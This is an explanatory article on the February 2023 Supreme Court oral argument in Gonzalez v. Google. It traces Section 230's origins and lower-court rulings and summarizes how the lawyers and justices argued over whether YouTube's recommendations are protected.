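# The Supreme Court oral argument in Gonzalez v. Google on algorithmic recommendations

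## The law, the lawsuit and the question before the Court

*Gonzalez v. Google* was the first case in which the US Supreme Court considered the reach of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Court heard oral argument on 21 February 2023. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State (ISIS) gunmen in Paris in 2015, had sued Google, the owner of YouTube, partly because YouTube recommended the group's videos to users. The question was whether Section 230's protection covers a platform's choice of which videos to recommend to which viewers. The justices sent the case back to the lower court without answering that question.

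### Section 230 and the ruling behind it

The law was in part a response to a libel suit over an online bulletin board. In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy, a service with at least two million subscribers, posted messages on its "Money Talk" board accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud. The firm sued Prodigy. In defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper can be liable for a libel even if it didn't know the statement was there, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, treated Prodigy as a publisher.

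Ain ruled this way because Prodigy moderated what its users posted. The company advertised itself as a family service, ran software that screened postings for offensive language, and gave its "Board Leaders" a tool for deleting notes. Its rival CompuServe had won an earlier case because it had "little or no editorial control" over what it carried. Prodigy objected that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but Ain held that the company's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to greater liability. Under this reasoning, a service that removed nothing faced less legal risk than one that tried to remove offensive posts.

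Ain had not yet found Prodigy liable. The MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that a trial would still have to settle whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care. Stratton Oakmont agreed in late October to drop its $200 million claim before trial, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). But the incentive Ain's ruling had created was clear, and Congress removed it the following February.

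Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Clause (c)(1), the single sentence at issue in *Gonzalez*, provides that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Clause (c)(2) separately bars liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the provider considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", and for giving others the technical means to block such material. The list of exceptions includes federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims, but not civil suits over terrorism.

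The later argument relied heavily on two definitions. Under (f)(3), an information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A website can therefore be protected as the host of one item and unprotected as the author of the next, and the words "in part" allow for both on the same page. The other definition, in (f)(4), covers the access software provider, which the law counts as a kind of interactive computer service. Such a provider offers software or tools that do any of a long list of things to content, including "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it and display, search, organize or reorganize it. This list comes close to describing a recommendation algorithm. The lawyers in *Gonzalez* disagreed about whether Congress, by naming these activities to define who gets the protection, also meant to protect the activities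 themselves.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit became the first appeals court to examine Section 230 thoroughly, and it read the law broadly. A prankster had posted the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle businessman, on America Online in advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Within days Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that Section 230 protected America Online only from the strict liability of a publisher, and that once he had complained, it was liable as a distributor that knew about the posts. The court disagreed. Chief Judge Wilkinson treated distributor liability as a kind of publisher liability, and reasoned that liability on notice would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about. He held that the law bars suits that blame a service for performing "traditional editorial functions",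 such as deciding whether to run, remove, delay or change an item. His examples don't include recommending, which he had no reason to consider in 1997.

### The suit against Google

Nohemi Gonzalez was 23 and studying in Paris for the autumn. On 13 November 2015 she was having dinner with friends at a café when three ISIS gunmen fired at the diners and killed her. The shooting was one of several attacks ISIS carried out in the city that day. Her father, Reynaldo Gonzalez, sued Google, Twitter and Facebook in June 2016. Other relatives later joined the suit, and the amended complaint named only Google.

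The family sued under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets US nationals recover triple damages for injuries suffered "by reason of an act of international terrorism". The Act originally applied only to those who committed such acts. In 2016 Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), which extended liability to anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" or who conspires with the attacker, if a designated foreign terrorist organization committed, planned or authorized the attack. The family brought both direct and secondary liability claims.

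The fullest account of the family's allegations is in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), the decision that the Supreme Court later reviewed. It came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The family alleged that ISIS used YouTube to recruit, threaten and plan, and that Google knew this, had received complaints, and removed accounts inconsistently. They alleged that Google's algorithms used viewing history to recommend ISIS videos to people likely to want them. They also alleged that Google approved ISIS videos for advertising and shared the revenue with the group.

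The gaps in the complaint mattered as much. The family did not allege that Google had singled out ISIS videos for promotion or designed YouTube to encourage them, and they conceded that its policies forbade them. They did not say how much advertising money was involved. The link to the Paris attack was also weak. Two of the twelve attackers had posted links to ISIS videos on social media, and one of the café gunmen had appeared in a 2014 recruitment video, but the court's summary of the complaint includes no claim that YouTube's software had recommended anything to any of the attackers.

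A magistrate judge in California dismissed the suit on the pleadings, so the courts took the allegations as true. Nobody gathered evidence, and no judge determined how YouTube's recommendations worked in 2015.

### Force, Dyroff and neutral tools

Before the Gonzalez appeal was decided, two federal appeals courts had ruled on recommendations, both in 2019 and both in favor of the website. The Second Circuit's *Force v. Facebook, Inc* (2019) arose from Hamas attacks on five Americans in Israel. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's algorithms had delivered Hamas material to the attackers' own news feeds, a more direct link than the Gonzalez family alleged, but they lost. Judge Christopher Droney wrote for the 2–1 majority that such matchmaking had been part of the internet "since its beginning", according to Courthouse News' *Facebook Not Liable for Connecting Terrorists Among Users*. *Facebook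 Shielded by CDA Immunity Against Federal Claims* (2019), a note by the law firm Proskauer, reports the majority's view that a service keeps full immunity whatever its "selection process", as long as a third party willingly supplied the essential content. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this point, arguing that when Facebook suggests something, it sends its own message that it thinks this reader will like the item, and that its suggestions also help build real social networks.

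The other case, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, came from the Ninth Circuit itself. A message board called Experience Project used machine learning to recommend groups to its users and emailed them about new posts. Wesley Greer asked there about buying heroin, got a notification when a dealer replied, and died from fentanyl in the heroin he bought. The court held that recommendations and notifications were "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others" and so were not the website's own content. In 2020, the Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

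*Dyroff* largely determined the outcome in *Gonzalez*. Judge Morgan Christen, writing for the Ninth Circuit in June 2021, first rejected three arguments that Section 230 did not apply at all. Although the attack happened abroad, the relevant location was where a court would impose liability. JASTA had not implicitly repealed Section 230, because both laws could operate together. And Section 230's exception for federal criminal law covered only prosecutions, not private suits based on a criminal statute.

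Christen then asked whether the family was treating Google as a publisher. The family said it was not, arguing that the law forbids Google to supply ISIS with a platform just as it forbids Wal-Mart to supply the group with fertilizer or even food. Christen answered that the support they complained of was publication itself.

The remaining question was whose content it was. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a website becomes a part-author only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and offering "neutral tools" does not count. Christen drew the idea from older cases. A dating site that matched users by their profiles kept its immunity when a prankster posted a false profile of an actress. Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, lost part of its immunity because it made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and select their preferences for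 flatmates on the same points from preset answers. These requirements drew out discriminatory statements that housing law forbids. The site remained immune for an open comments box, where users wrote what they liked.

On this view, YouTube resembled the dating site because its algorithms treated ISIS videos like any others and responded to what users had chosen to watch. Christen granted that the system was more sophisticated than a search engine but thought "the core principle is the same". She limited the holding to content-neutral algorithms "without more".

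The comparison with search is the weakest step. Watching a video is not a request in the way that typing a query is, so treating both as "inputs" assumes much of what the two sides were disputing. Section 230 also does not contain the word "neutral", and the test drew criticism at the Supreme Court hearing.

Two of the three judges on the panel would have ruled against Google on this point if they had felt free to. Judge Marsha Berzon joined Christen's opinion "reluctantly", because *Dyroff* bound her. Otherwise she would have held that targeted recommendations are not publishing, since a newspaper never chose stories for each reader by guessing at that reader's tastes. She compared the algorithms to "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter" and urged the full court to reconsider its precedent. Judge Ronald Gould, dissenting in part, would have let the family's claims proceed to the evidence-gathering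 stage. Christen wrote that the law "shelters more activity than Congress envisioned it would", but she left the remedy to Congress. The Ninth Circuit (2022) refused to rehear the case that January, and Gould dissented again.

### Immunity and liability

The claim about advertising money went differently, and it shows a distinction the justices kept returning to between immunity, which is whether Section 230 bars a claim, and liability, which is whether the defendant's conduct breaks some other law, here the Anti-Terrorism Act. A plaintiff has to win on both. A ruling that Section 230 does not protect recommendations would remove one defense without making it unlawful to recommend a video. That defense is still valuable because it can end a suit before the expense of gathering evidence.

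The Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 did not bar the family's claim that Google had paid ISIS, because Google could have stopped the alleged payments without changing any videos. It was apparently the first appeals court to decide the point. But the panel found that the claim failed under the Anti-Terrorism Act. Google had not itself committed terrorism, since its payments did not appear intended to intimidate anyone, and the family's own account was that Google sought profit. Nor had the family shown a conspiracy. The aiding-and-abetting claim came closer, because the panel accepted that Google's alleged help was knowing, but it could not call that help "substantial" when the complaint gave no amount. The family had earlier declined a chance to amend these claims.

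In the same opinion, the panel decided a companion case brought by the family of Nawras Alassaf, one of 39 people killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017. The family had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, making many of the same allegations. The trial judge had dismissed the suit without reaching Section 230, and the panel declined to be the first to rule on immunity. It considered only liability and held that the companies' alleged assistance to ISIS, which lasted many years and was central to the group's growth, was enough for the suit to proceed. The two similar complaints had opposite outcomes largely because the panel considered immunity only in Gonzalez.

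The Supreme Court agreed to hear both cases. The second, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, concerned what counts as aiding and abetting terrorism and was argued on 22 February, the day after *Gonzalez*. Although *Gonzalez* was argued first, its outcome depended partly on *Taamneh*. If allegations like these did not amount to aiding terrorism, the Gonzalez family's main claims would fail however the Court read Section 230. The Court eventually disposed of *Gonzalez* on that basis.

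### The hearing

The official transcript, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), runs to 164 pages. The argument began at 10:03 a.m. and ended at 12:44 p.m. Eric Schnapper spoke first, for the family, followed by Deputy Solicitor General Malcolm Stewart for the United States and Lisa Blatt for Google. The government appeared as an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, rather than as a party. It supported vacatur, which would set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment. According to the docket in Certpool's *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC*, the Court granted the government's request to take part and to extend the time for argument. Schnapper's opening turn fills 67 pages of the transcript, compared with 44 for Stewart and 47 for Blatt.

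The overlap between the two cases came up within minutes. When pressed on what YouTube had done wrong, Schnapper replied that encouraging people to watch ISIS videos would be aiding and abetting ISIS, and added that he would say more about that the next day.

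## The family's and the government's case that recommendations are not protected

Eric Schnapper began the family's argument by reading clause (c)(1), a single sentence, as three separate conditions. On his reading, a website is protected only if the claim treats it as a publisher, the material comes from someone else, and the website is acting as an interactive computer service at the time. He told the justices that different kinds of recommendation fail different conditions.

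### Encouragement as the platform's own act

On the first condition, Schnapper gave "publisher" its meaning in defamation law. He took his test from *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, a 2022 Fourth Circuit case about online background checks. Under that test, a claim treats a website as a publisher only if it blames the site for spreading someone else's content and the harm comes from that content itself. He said the family's claim was instead that YouTube had encouraged people to watch ISIS videos.

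Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that most of the complaint faulted Google for leaving ISIS on the site at all, and Schnapper confirmed that the family no longer argued this. In the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, he calls such claims the "heartland of the statute". He accepted that YouTube would still be immune if it stopped recommending things and left "all sorts of horrible stuff" up. He reasoned that recommending must be a further act, since a site can host everything without recommending anything. In his rebuttal, he offered as evidence Google's own search page, which has a box and some cartoons but doesn't feature any content.

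He did not think automation mattered either. If Prodigy had employed clerks in 1996 to track customers' interests on file cards, he said, the law would have applied to the clerks exactly as it applies to software. He also thought it was irrelevant to Section 230 that YouTube used the same algorithm for cooking videos and ISIS videos, a point Justice Clarence Thomas had raised.

Schnapper's clearest example was the notification email in *Dyroff*. In about 26 words, it announced an update on the question of where to buy heroin in Jacksonville and gave links to it. The dealer had written the post, but Schnapper said the law did not protect the email, which the website had written itself. His argument is strongest here because nobody else could have written those words. It is harder to make against YouTube, which writes no such sentence to its viewers, so Schnapper had to find the company's own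 contribution in what they see on the screen.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the whole approach conflicted with the definition in (f)(4), which lists activities such as picking, choosing and organizing content. He asked how a website could lose protection for doing the same things that make it an interactive computer service. "We don't usually read a statute to, in essence, defeat itself," he said. Schnapper replied that the list defines only access software providers, one of three kinds of interactive computer service, and that YouTube belongs to the other two, an information service or a system. He said the list made sense in 1996, when CompuServe and Prodigy gave customers software on diskettes. On that reading the list doesn't apply to YouTube, but this doesn't explain why Congress would have wanted to protect a company that ships diskettes when it organizes content, yet expose a company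 that runs a website to liability for doing the same.

### The thumbnail exchange

Schnapper addressed the problem of authorship by pointing to thumbnails, the small clickable pictures YouTube shows for videos. He said that YouTube makes part of each thumbnail and uses it to get people to click. This argument rested on his second condition, that the material must come from someone else.

Justice Samuel Alito began by asking whether YouTube would be publishing thumbnails if it displayed them purely at random. Schnapper said yes, but added that the injury in the ISIS example doesn't come from the thumbnail, which is usually harmless. Alito told him, "I don't know where you're drawing the line."

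Chief Justice John Roberts raised a comparison that Google's side had suggested, in which a customer asks a bookseller for a book about Roger Maris, the baseball player, and the bookseller says it's on the table with the other sports books. Schnapper was wary of where this would lead, and eventually offered a different example, in which a customer says he is interested in sports books and the shop hands him a catalogue that it wrote itself. Schnapper said the law would protect YouTube if a user asked for an ISIS video and YouTube simply played one. But YouTube responds with a page of thumbnails, which he regarded as the catalogue. Roberts asked whether the shop would then be liable for the catalogue and not for the books, and Schnapper agreed.

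Alito said he was "completely confused by whatever argument you're making at the present time". He asked about someone who searches for ISIS videos and gets thumbnails of them. Schnapper called each thumbnail a "joint creation" of YouTube and the user who posted the video. Alito asked whether this was true of every thumbnail YouTube displays, and Schnapper said it was. Alito then asked whether YouTube shouldn't use thumbnails at all if it wants protection. "That's the problem they have with the way the statute's written," Schnapper said. Alito suggested a bare list instead, "ISIS video 1, ISIS video 2", and Schnapper accepted that this would be publishing third-party content.

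Sotomayor got Schnapper, the family's lawyer, to say what YouTube contributed to the jointly created thumbnail. He said the picture comes from the user and the embedded URL, the web address that the click leads to, comes from YouTube. She objected that a URL only gives a computer the video's location. He answered that it is still information under the statute, no different from the location written out in an email.

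Justice Amy Coney Barrett then asked, what if YouTube took a screenshot of the ISIS video and included no URL? Schnapper conceded that this would be "pure third-party content". Barrett asked, "So this is just about how YouTube set it up?" and he said that in this context it was. He argued that YouTube had adopted a technology that didn't exist in 1996 and should have asked Congress to cover it.

The concession seriously weakened the family's case. It meant that two pages could look identical, carry the same videos and do the same harm, yet only one would be protected, because of a line of code that the viewer never reads. It also made YouTube's choice of video irrelevant, although the family had sued over that choice.

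The government agreed with Schnapper about the outcome but rejected this part of his argument. Malcolm Stewart told Barrett that a thumbnail and a screenshot contain basically the same information. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur* had already argued that a URL is an address, and that creating one is a technical step any online platform must take to make a user's video visible. The brief also cited the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, a related law that restricted certain communications on the web but specified that providing a hypertext link does not count as a communication.

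Lisa Blatt, for Google, raised the more basic objection that the complaint never mentioned thumbnails. She said she had been "literally trying to figure out what he was talking about". This mattered because the courts had dismissed the suit on the complaint alone. Schnapper himself had told Sotomayor that the complaint did not describe YouTube's practices in detail.

Schnapper made his better argument only after Barrett noted that he kept talking about who created the content and not about what it means to treat someone as a publisher. He said the questions had led him to focus on that, but he also thought a claim about the thumbnail does not treat YouTube as the publisher of the video. This argument doesn't depend on URLs and would hold despite the screenshot. But he added that the thumbnail harms nobody, which brings back the difficulty in his own test. If the harm comes from the video,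 Google can say that the suit is about the video after all. Schnapper needed encouragement to be a wrong in itself, and he relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act to make it one. He acknowledged that few other laws would.

Others had noticed before the hearing that the family's position had changed. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, complained of "two mutually incompatible theories" in a brief it signed, and noted that the family's original petition had relied on the lower-court dissents and reluctant concurrences.

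### "Up next" and the unrequested video

Schnapper relied on the third condition for YouTube's "Up next" feature. When a viewer picks one video, YouTube queues and automatically plays others the viewer hasn't asked for. He argued that a company is no longer acting as an interactive computer service when it goes beyond delivering what a user requested. As an analogy, he said the Supreme Court is technically an interactive computer service because it has a website, but was not acting as one during that morning's argument.

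The argument has some basis in the text of Section 230, which defines an interactive computer service as one that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". The family argued in its brief that a service provides access only when a user makes a specific request, such as clicking on a video link. The Department of Justice answered that anyone who opens the YouTube website or app has received access to YouTube's server, whatever appears there. It added that the family had not disputed YouTube's status as an interactive computer service in the lower courts. The government's reading seems more natural, since the definition refers to access to a server and does not mention requests for particular items.

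The family could point to "Up next" more easily than to thumbnails because the complaint described it and included a screenshot of the sidebar listing five videos. Sotomayor soon turned to liability, asking how sending unrequested videos became aiding and abetting, even if she accepted that Section 230 did not protect it. Schnapper conceded that recommending or autoplaying an ISIS video would not be enough by itself, because aiding and abetting requires knowledge.

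A viewer's request would not necessarily have protected YouTube either. Thomas asked about a button that a viewer could click for "more like this". Schnapper said that if the button produced more thumbnails, the result was still outside the statute. Together, the two theories protected very little of how YouTube actually works. Under them, thumbnails were unprotected even when a viewer asked for videos, and when YouTube showed them without a request, it was no longer acting as an interactive computer service.

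### Feeds, search engines and retweets

Justice Elena Kagan asked Schnapper what else would lose protection under his argument. She asked him whether each of three practices was protected: the YouTube suggestions he was complaining about, a Facebook or Twitter feed that puts some posts above others, and an ordinary search engine, which she called "one giant recommendation system".

Schnapper started with search. If a search for John Doe returns a link to a defamatory story, he argued, the search engine is not liable for the story. Nor is it liable for showing a snippet from the story that calls Doe a shoplifter, because it didn't write the snippet. But he thought it could be liable for the order in which it ranks the results, depending on what had happened.

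Kagan seemed surprised that Schnapper would take his argument "all the way" to an ordinary search engine. Schnapper cited the European Union's fine on Google, which he put at 2.3 billion euros, for using its rankings to wipe out competition, a fair example of how a ranking can break a law regardless of what the results contain. This did not reassure Kagan, who spoke of the difficulty of drawing lines and wondered whether that was a job for Congress. Schnapper conceded that the difficulty was real. He never addressed ranked feeds. He had said earlier that Twitter might be a cleaner case than YouTube because it shows users the posts themselves, but if the order of search results can bring liability, it's hard to see why the order of a feed could not.

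Clause (c)(1) protects users of an interactive computer service as well as providers, so Barrett asked what would happen if she retweeted an ISIS video. Schnapper tried to avoid the question by reading "user" narrowly, as a word he thought was meant for businesses like FedEx Office, which let customers go online through their computers. Barrett asked him to assume she disagreed, and whether she would lose protection as a Twitter user if she retweeted something, liked it or wrote "check this out". "That's content you've created," he said. On his account, Section 230 would not stop someone from suing her over a retweet, though whether the retweet amounted to aiding terrorism was a separate question.

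Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who spoke last in this round, said she was "thoroughly confused". She suspected that the discussion had mixed up immunity under Section 230 with liability for aiding and abetting. She had understood Schnapper's brief to say that the law protects platforms only from claims that they failed to block or remove content. Her wording almost exactly matches a sentence in the government's brief. She told Schnapper she thought he would win on that narrow reading unless his recommendation claim was really a complaint about hosting. She also told him, "I don't see three elements. I see literally a sentence." Schnapper agreed with her about the law's purpose but returned to his three elements.

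### Stewart's own-conduct theory

Stewart relied on only one of Schnapper's conditions. He accepted that YouTube was acting as an interactive computer service and that ISIS alone had created the ISIS videos. But he argued that (c)(1) only stops a court from treating YouTube as the publisher or speaker of those videos. In his view, YouTube directs videos to particular viewers and the people who post them do not, so a claim about who gets which video is a claim about YouTube's own conduct.

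Stewart went back to the Roger Maris example. He supposed that a state law protected booksellers from liability for the content of the books they sell, and that someone sued a bookseller for saying that the Maris book is over there on the table. The law would not apply, he said, because "this is a statement about the book, not the contents of the book". The suit would still be absurd, and a court would throw it out because telling a customer where a book is breaks no law. The bookseller would also keep its immunity for the book's contents. Thomas asked about a bookseller who said the book was "with the other trustworthy books". Stewart thought that might conceivably be grounds for a suit, but under some other law.

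The government's brief treats a recommendation as a message from YouTube even when YouTube writes nothing. A note saying "You should watch this" would plainly be the company's own message. On the government's view, putting an unrequested video in a user's queue implicitly tells her that YouTube thinks she will like it, a point Judge Katzmann had made in his *Force* dissent. At the hearing, Stewart relied less on the implied message. When Kavanaugh asked whether an algorithm's priorities were the platform's own speech, Stewart preferred to call them its "own conduct" and "own choice". That position is easier to defend, because an opponent can answer the implied-message theory by saying that everything a publisher prints implies that it is worth reading.

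Stewart's theory left platforms considerable protection. Alito described a hypothetical in which a restaurant posts a fake video of rats in a rival's kitchen and YouTube, knowing the video is false, refuses to take it down. Stewart said that Section 230 would still bar a suit against YouTube. The Department of Justice also proposed that a court deciding whether a recommendation was unlawful should ignore YouTube's hosting of the video and analyze the claim as if YouTube had recommended a video on somebody else's site.

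Stewart argued that most claims over recommendations would then fail for reasons unrelated to Section 230. As he understood the common law, recommending a book that turns out to be defamatory is not defamation unless the recommendation repeats the libel. If YouTube added a blurb saying that a video shows John Smith to be a murderer, it could be liable for the blurb. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress would require proof that the platform meant to cause distress. But an antitrust claim against a search engine that favored its own products might succeed, and he saw no reason why it shouldn't. Roberts doubted that the law in any of these areas was as settled as Stewart suggested.

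The government supported the family on Section 230, but in *Twitter v. Taamneh* it was arguing that very similar allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting terrorism. In effect, it was contending that the family should lose its main claim anyway. Stewart said the government's interest was in preserving the distinction between the content and the platform's choices, not in letting this suit go forward.

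Stewart was worried about cases like a job site that matches employers' openings with applicants' qualifications. Suppose its software steered better-paid professional jobs to white applicants and worse-paid jobs to black applicants with the same qualifications. This could be described as a choice about which content goes to which users, but the complaint would be that the site had used race to make that choice. Nobody would be objecting to the listings themselves or to their presence on the site. Stewart said that Section 230 should not protect the site's use of race.

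### Kagan's objection

Kagan thought Stewart was minimizing the effects of his position. "You can't present this content without making choices," she told him. A platform always has to decide how to present content and what to put first, and plaintiffs in suits like this one say those decisions amplified a message and made the harm worse. If any plaintiff can sue over those decisions instead of the content, the protection for the content may be worth little.

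Stewart replied that the same could be said of hiring. YouTube can't operate without employees, but Google had accepted in its brief that Section 230 would not shield it from a claim of unlawful employment discrimination. He argued that having to make some choice does not make a platform immune when it makes an illegal one. He applied this reasoning even to trivial choices. Google's search engine recognizes a misspelled name, whereas the Supreme Court's docket search had found nothing when he left the last letter off "Google". In his view, both were design decisions by the sites, so Section 230 applied to neither, and a suit over either would fail because no law forbids it.

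The hiring comparison shows that a choice can be unavoidable and still unprotected. It doesn't quite answer Kagan's point, because a company has to put content in some order to publish it, whereas hiring can be separate from publishing. The job site example is a better answer, but it also differs from *Gonzalez*. Steering jobs by race is wrong regardless of what is in the listings, while recommending a video to someone who will like it is a problem only if something is wrong with the video.

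Jackson also asked how "Up next" differed from a newspaper's decision to put an offensive item on page 1 rather than page 20. Stewart answered that a newspaper's front page is the same for everybody, while YouTube sends different things to different people. He said a platform could use that ability to find users receptive to ISIS and send them more and more extreme videos. That explains why targeting might be more dangerous, but his theory doesn't depend on targeting. If Section 230 doesn't protect a platform's own choices, it doesn't protect a front page that is the same for everybody either.

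Barrett asked Stewart about a Google search for ISIS that ranked articles and videos by ISIS above articles about it, and he said it would be the same as this case. When she asked about retweeting, he said Section 230 would at least prevent a court from treating her as the author of the original post, but he wasn't sure whether the retweet itself could be grounds for liability. She said the logic of his position left her unprotected, and he more or less agreed. The one difference he offered was that a person decides whether to retweet each tweet, while in YouTube's case there is "no live human being making that choice on an individualized basis". If anything, this difference makes the retweet look more like the user's own act.

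Schnapper and Stewart agreed that Section 230 protects hosting an ISIS video but not ranking search results. They disagreed about what makes a recommendation unprotected. Schnapper thought it depended on who had made each part of what the viewer saw and whether the viewer had asked for it. Stewart thought neither mattered, only whether the plaintiffs were suing YouTube over the video or over its own decision about where to send it. YouTube could have met Schnapper's objection to thumbnails by switching to plain screenshots, but no redesign would have met Stewart's objection, because any order YouTube put the videos in would still have been its own choice.

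## Google's case, neutral algorithms and AI-generated content

Lisa Blatt, for Google, agreed with Stewart that YouTube has to show videos in some order, but she drew the opposite conclusion. Every publisher has to choose an order, she argued, so a suit over the order is a suit over publishing, and (c)(1) bars it. The government had found an implied message in a video queue, and Blatt said in her opening, "All publishing requires organization and inherently conveys that same implicit message" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

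Blatt's argument was strong because the family had already conceded that nobody could sue YouTube for carrying ISIS videos. If plaintiffs could instead sue over where a video appears, a careful lawyer could always blame the same harm on its placement. Blatt said that even an alphabetical list of reviews would invite suits from anyone named Young, Williams or Zimmerman who thought it negligent to put them last. She called it "death by a thousand cuts" to leave such claims to the negligence law of 50 states.

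Roberts doubted that the text went that far. The ISIS videos came from someone else, but the list of suggested videos came from YouTube, and (c)(1) covers only information that another provider supplies. Blatt answered that the word "recommendation" doesn't appear on YouTube, which simply shows other people's videos. "The videos just don't appear out of thin air," Roberts said. Google's algorithms target them, and he thought it fair to call that targeting Google's own recommendation. Blatt replied that neither the statute nor defamation law depends on how closely a publisher tailors what it sends. Someone who passes on a libel because one particular listener might be interested has still published it. This explained publishing well but didn't answer Roberts's question about whose information the selection was.

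Blatt also disputed Kagan's description of Section 230 as "a pre-algorithm statute". Citing a history by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, she said that online discussion forums called newsgroups were already making recommendations in the early 1990s based on what users had been reading. Her other example, Amazon's feature suggesting further purchases, dates from 1997, a year after Congress passed the law, so only the newsgroups support her point.

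### Where the harm comes from

Blatt proposed that (c)(1) should bar a claim if the harm comes from third-party content, but allow it if the harm comes from the website's own speech or conduct, independently of that content. Her clearest example was the Ninth Circuit's ruling in this case on the alleged advertising payments to ISIS. Paying ISIS would be wrong whatever the videos contained, and in a suit over the payments, she said, "you're not treating them as a publisher; you're treating them as a financer".

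Blatt found the same test in *Henderson*, the Fourth Circuit decision Schnapper had also relied on. She called it "like 96 percent correct", objecting only to its discussion of publication at common law. Both sides could use the test because they applied it to different harms. Schnapper's claim was about YouTube's encouragement, while Blatt said the family's real argument was that ISIS had radicalized people. Once the family conceded that YouTube could distribute the videos, she asked what additional harm had come from how it organized them.

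The family had no good answer in this case because their complaint did not connect any recommendation to any of the attackers. The test is harder to apply when a viewer would never have found the video without the recommendation, because both then contribute to the harm. Blatt needed a reason to attribute that harm to the video alone.

Barrett probed the limits of the test with Sotomayor's example of a dating site that refuses to match Black people with white people. Blatt said Section 230 would "absolutely not" protect it, because the law against discrimination applies regardless of what the profiles say. Barrett then asked about an algorithm that predicted white readers would want only news about white people and screened out stories about racial justice. Blatt said this was unprotected too, since the site was sorting people by status. But she said that if a site chose to celebrate Black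 History Month, no reader could sue it for running too little white history.

Barrett asked, "Don't you think you're just fighting on liability?" To her, all of these were choices the website had made. Blatt's distinction works for the dating site, where refusing to match people is wrong whatever their profiles contain. It's less clear that it works for the news site, because nobody could tell what its white readers were missing without looking at the stories' content.

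### From "Up next" to endorsement

Thomas asked Blatt what kind of endorsement would fall outside Section 230. She described a continuum. At one end are phrases such as "Up next" and "Trending now", which she thought only express the hope implicit in all publishing that people will read the material. At the other end, a website endorses content so fully that it adopts the content as its own, and a plaintiff can sue over the endorsement.

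Alito asked Blatt whether a YouTube label identifying certain videos as coming from "responsible news providers" would be Google's own content. She said yes. Alito had searched YouTube for the day's news the day before, and the top results had all come from well-known news organizations. Blatt said that putting them at the top was not YouTube's speech. A viewer might well take the same message from the label and the ranking, but under Blatt's argument YouTube could be liable only for the label.

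Jackson asked whether Section 230 would cover a case in the middle of the continuum, in which an algorithm places a randomly chosen video in a "featured" box on YouTube's home page for a week, and the video turns out to be from ISIS. Blatt first answered "maybe not", because a court might read "featured" as an endorsement. After several more questions, she said Section 230 "absolutely" covered the home page, since every website has to have one, but she still treated the word "featured" as optional. She said her concern about such labels was for other websites, which use headings, checkmarks and emojis whose meanings she wasn't prepared to define.

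In his rebuttal, Schnapper said that Blatt had given an "extraordinarily expansive account" of what is inherent in publishing. He argued that a topic heading could say that Bob steals things all the time, and that a site can operate without "Trending now" or autoplay. He had a point about autoplay, which isn't needed to publish a video. The Bob example is a weaker objection, because Blatt had already accepted that a website is liable for its own defamatory statements.

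### Blocking and screening

Jackson's more basic objection was that both sides were reading too much into a law that Congress had written to encourage websites to remove offensive material. Its heading refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening. In her view, Congress wrote (c)(1) in response to the Prodigy ruling, so that courts would not hold a website automatically liable for what remains on it, and (c)(2) to protect its efforts to take things down. She thought neither clause concerned promotion. She said that protecting a platform whose algorithm pushed offensive material to the front would be "exactly the opposite of what Congress was trying to do".

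Blatt replied that (c)(2) protects a website when it removes something but "says nothing about what happens to the content that's left up". The more a site removes, the easier it is to argue that it knew, or should have known, about the rest. If (c)(1) were weak, she said, some websites would stop removing anything and others would take down whatever anyone might object to. She called this "the Truman Show versus a horror show", referring to the film The Truman Show, in which a man lives in a cheerful artificial town.

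She also relied on the exceptions in (e), one of which preserves federal criminal law. Very few federal crimes impose strict liability or make publication an element of the offense. If (c)(1) blocked only strict liability, or only laws about publishing, Congress would have had almost no reason to exempt criminal law from it.

This is a good answer to the idea that (c)(1) is mainly about defamation, but it doesn't show that (c)(1) covers recommendations. Stewart also read the clause as applying to many kinds of law, but only when the complaint is that a website hosted something, and the exceptions fit his reading equally well. So Blatt still depended on her first argument, that ordering content can't be separated from publishing it. When Jackson asked whether recommending a video was "tantamount" to leaving it on the site, Blatt said it was.

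### Pilaf, ISIS and the neutral algorithm

The Ninth Circuit had protected YouTube partly because its algorithms treated ISIS videos like any others. Thomas began the hearing with the same idea. In the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, he supposes that a viewer wants pilaf from Uzbekistan, not Louisiana. He could not see what made it unlawful for the same algorithm that finds pilaf videos for people who like pilaf to find ISIS videos for people who like ISIS. Roberts thought it might matter that YouTube had no algorithm aimed at terrorism, because that would make it harder to hold the company responsible for the selection.

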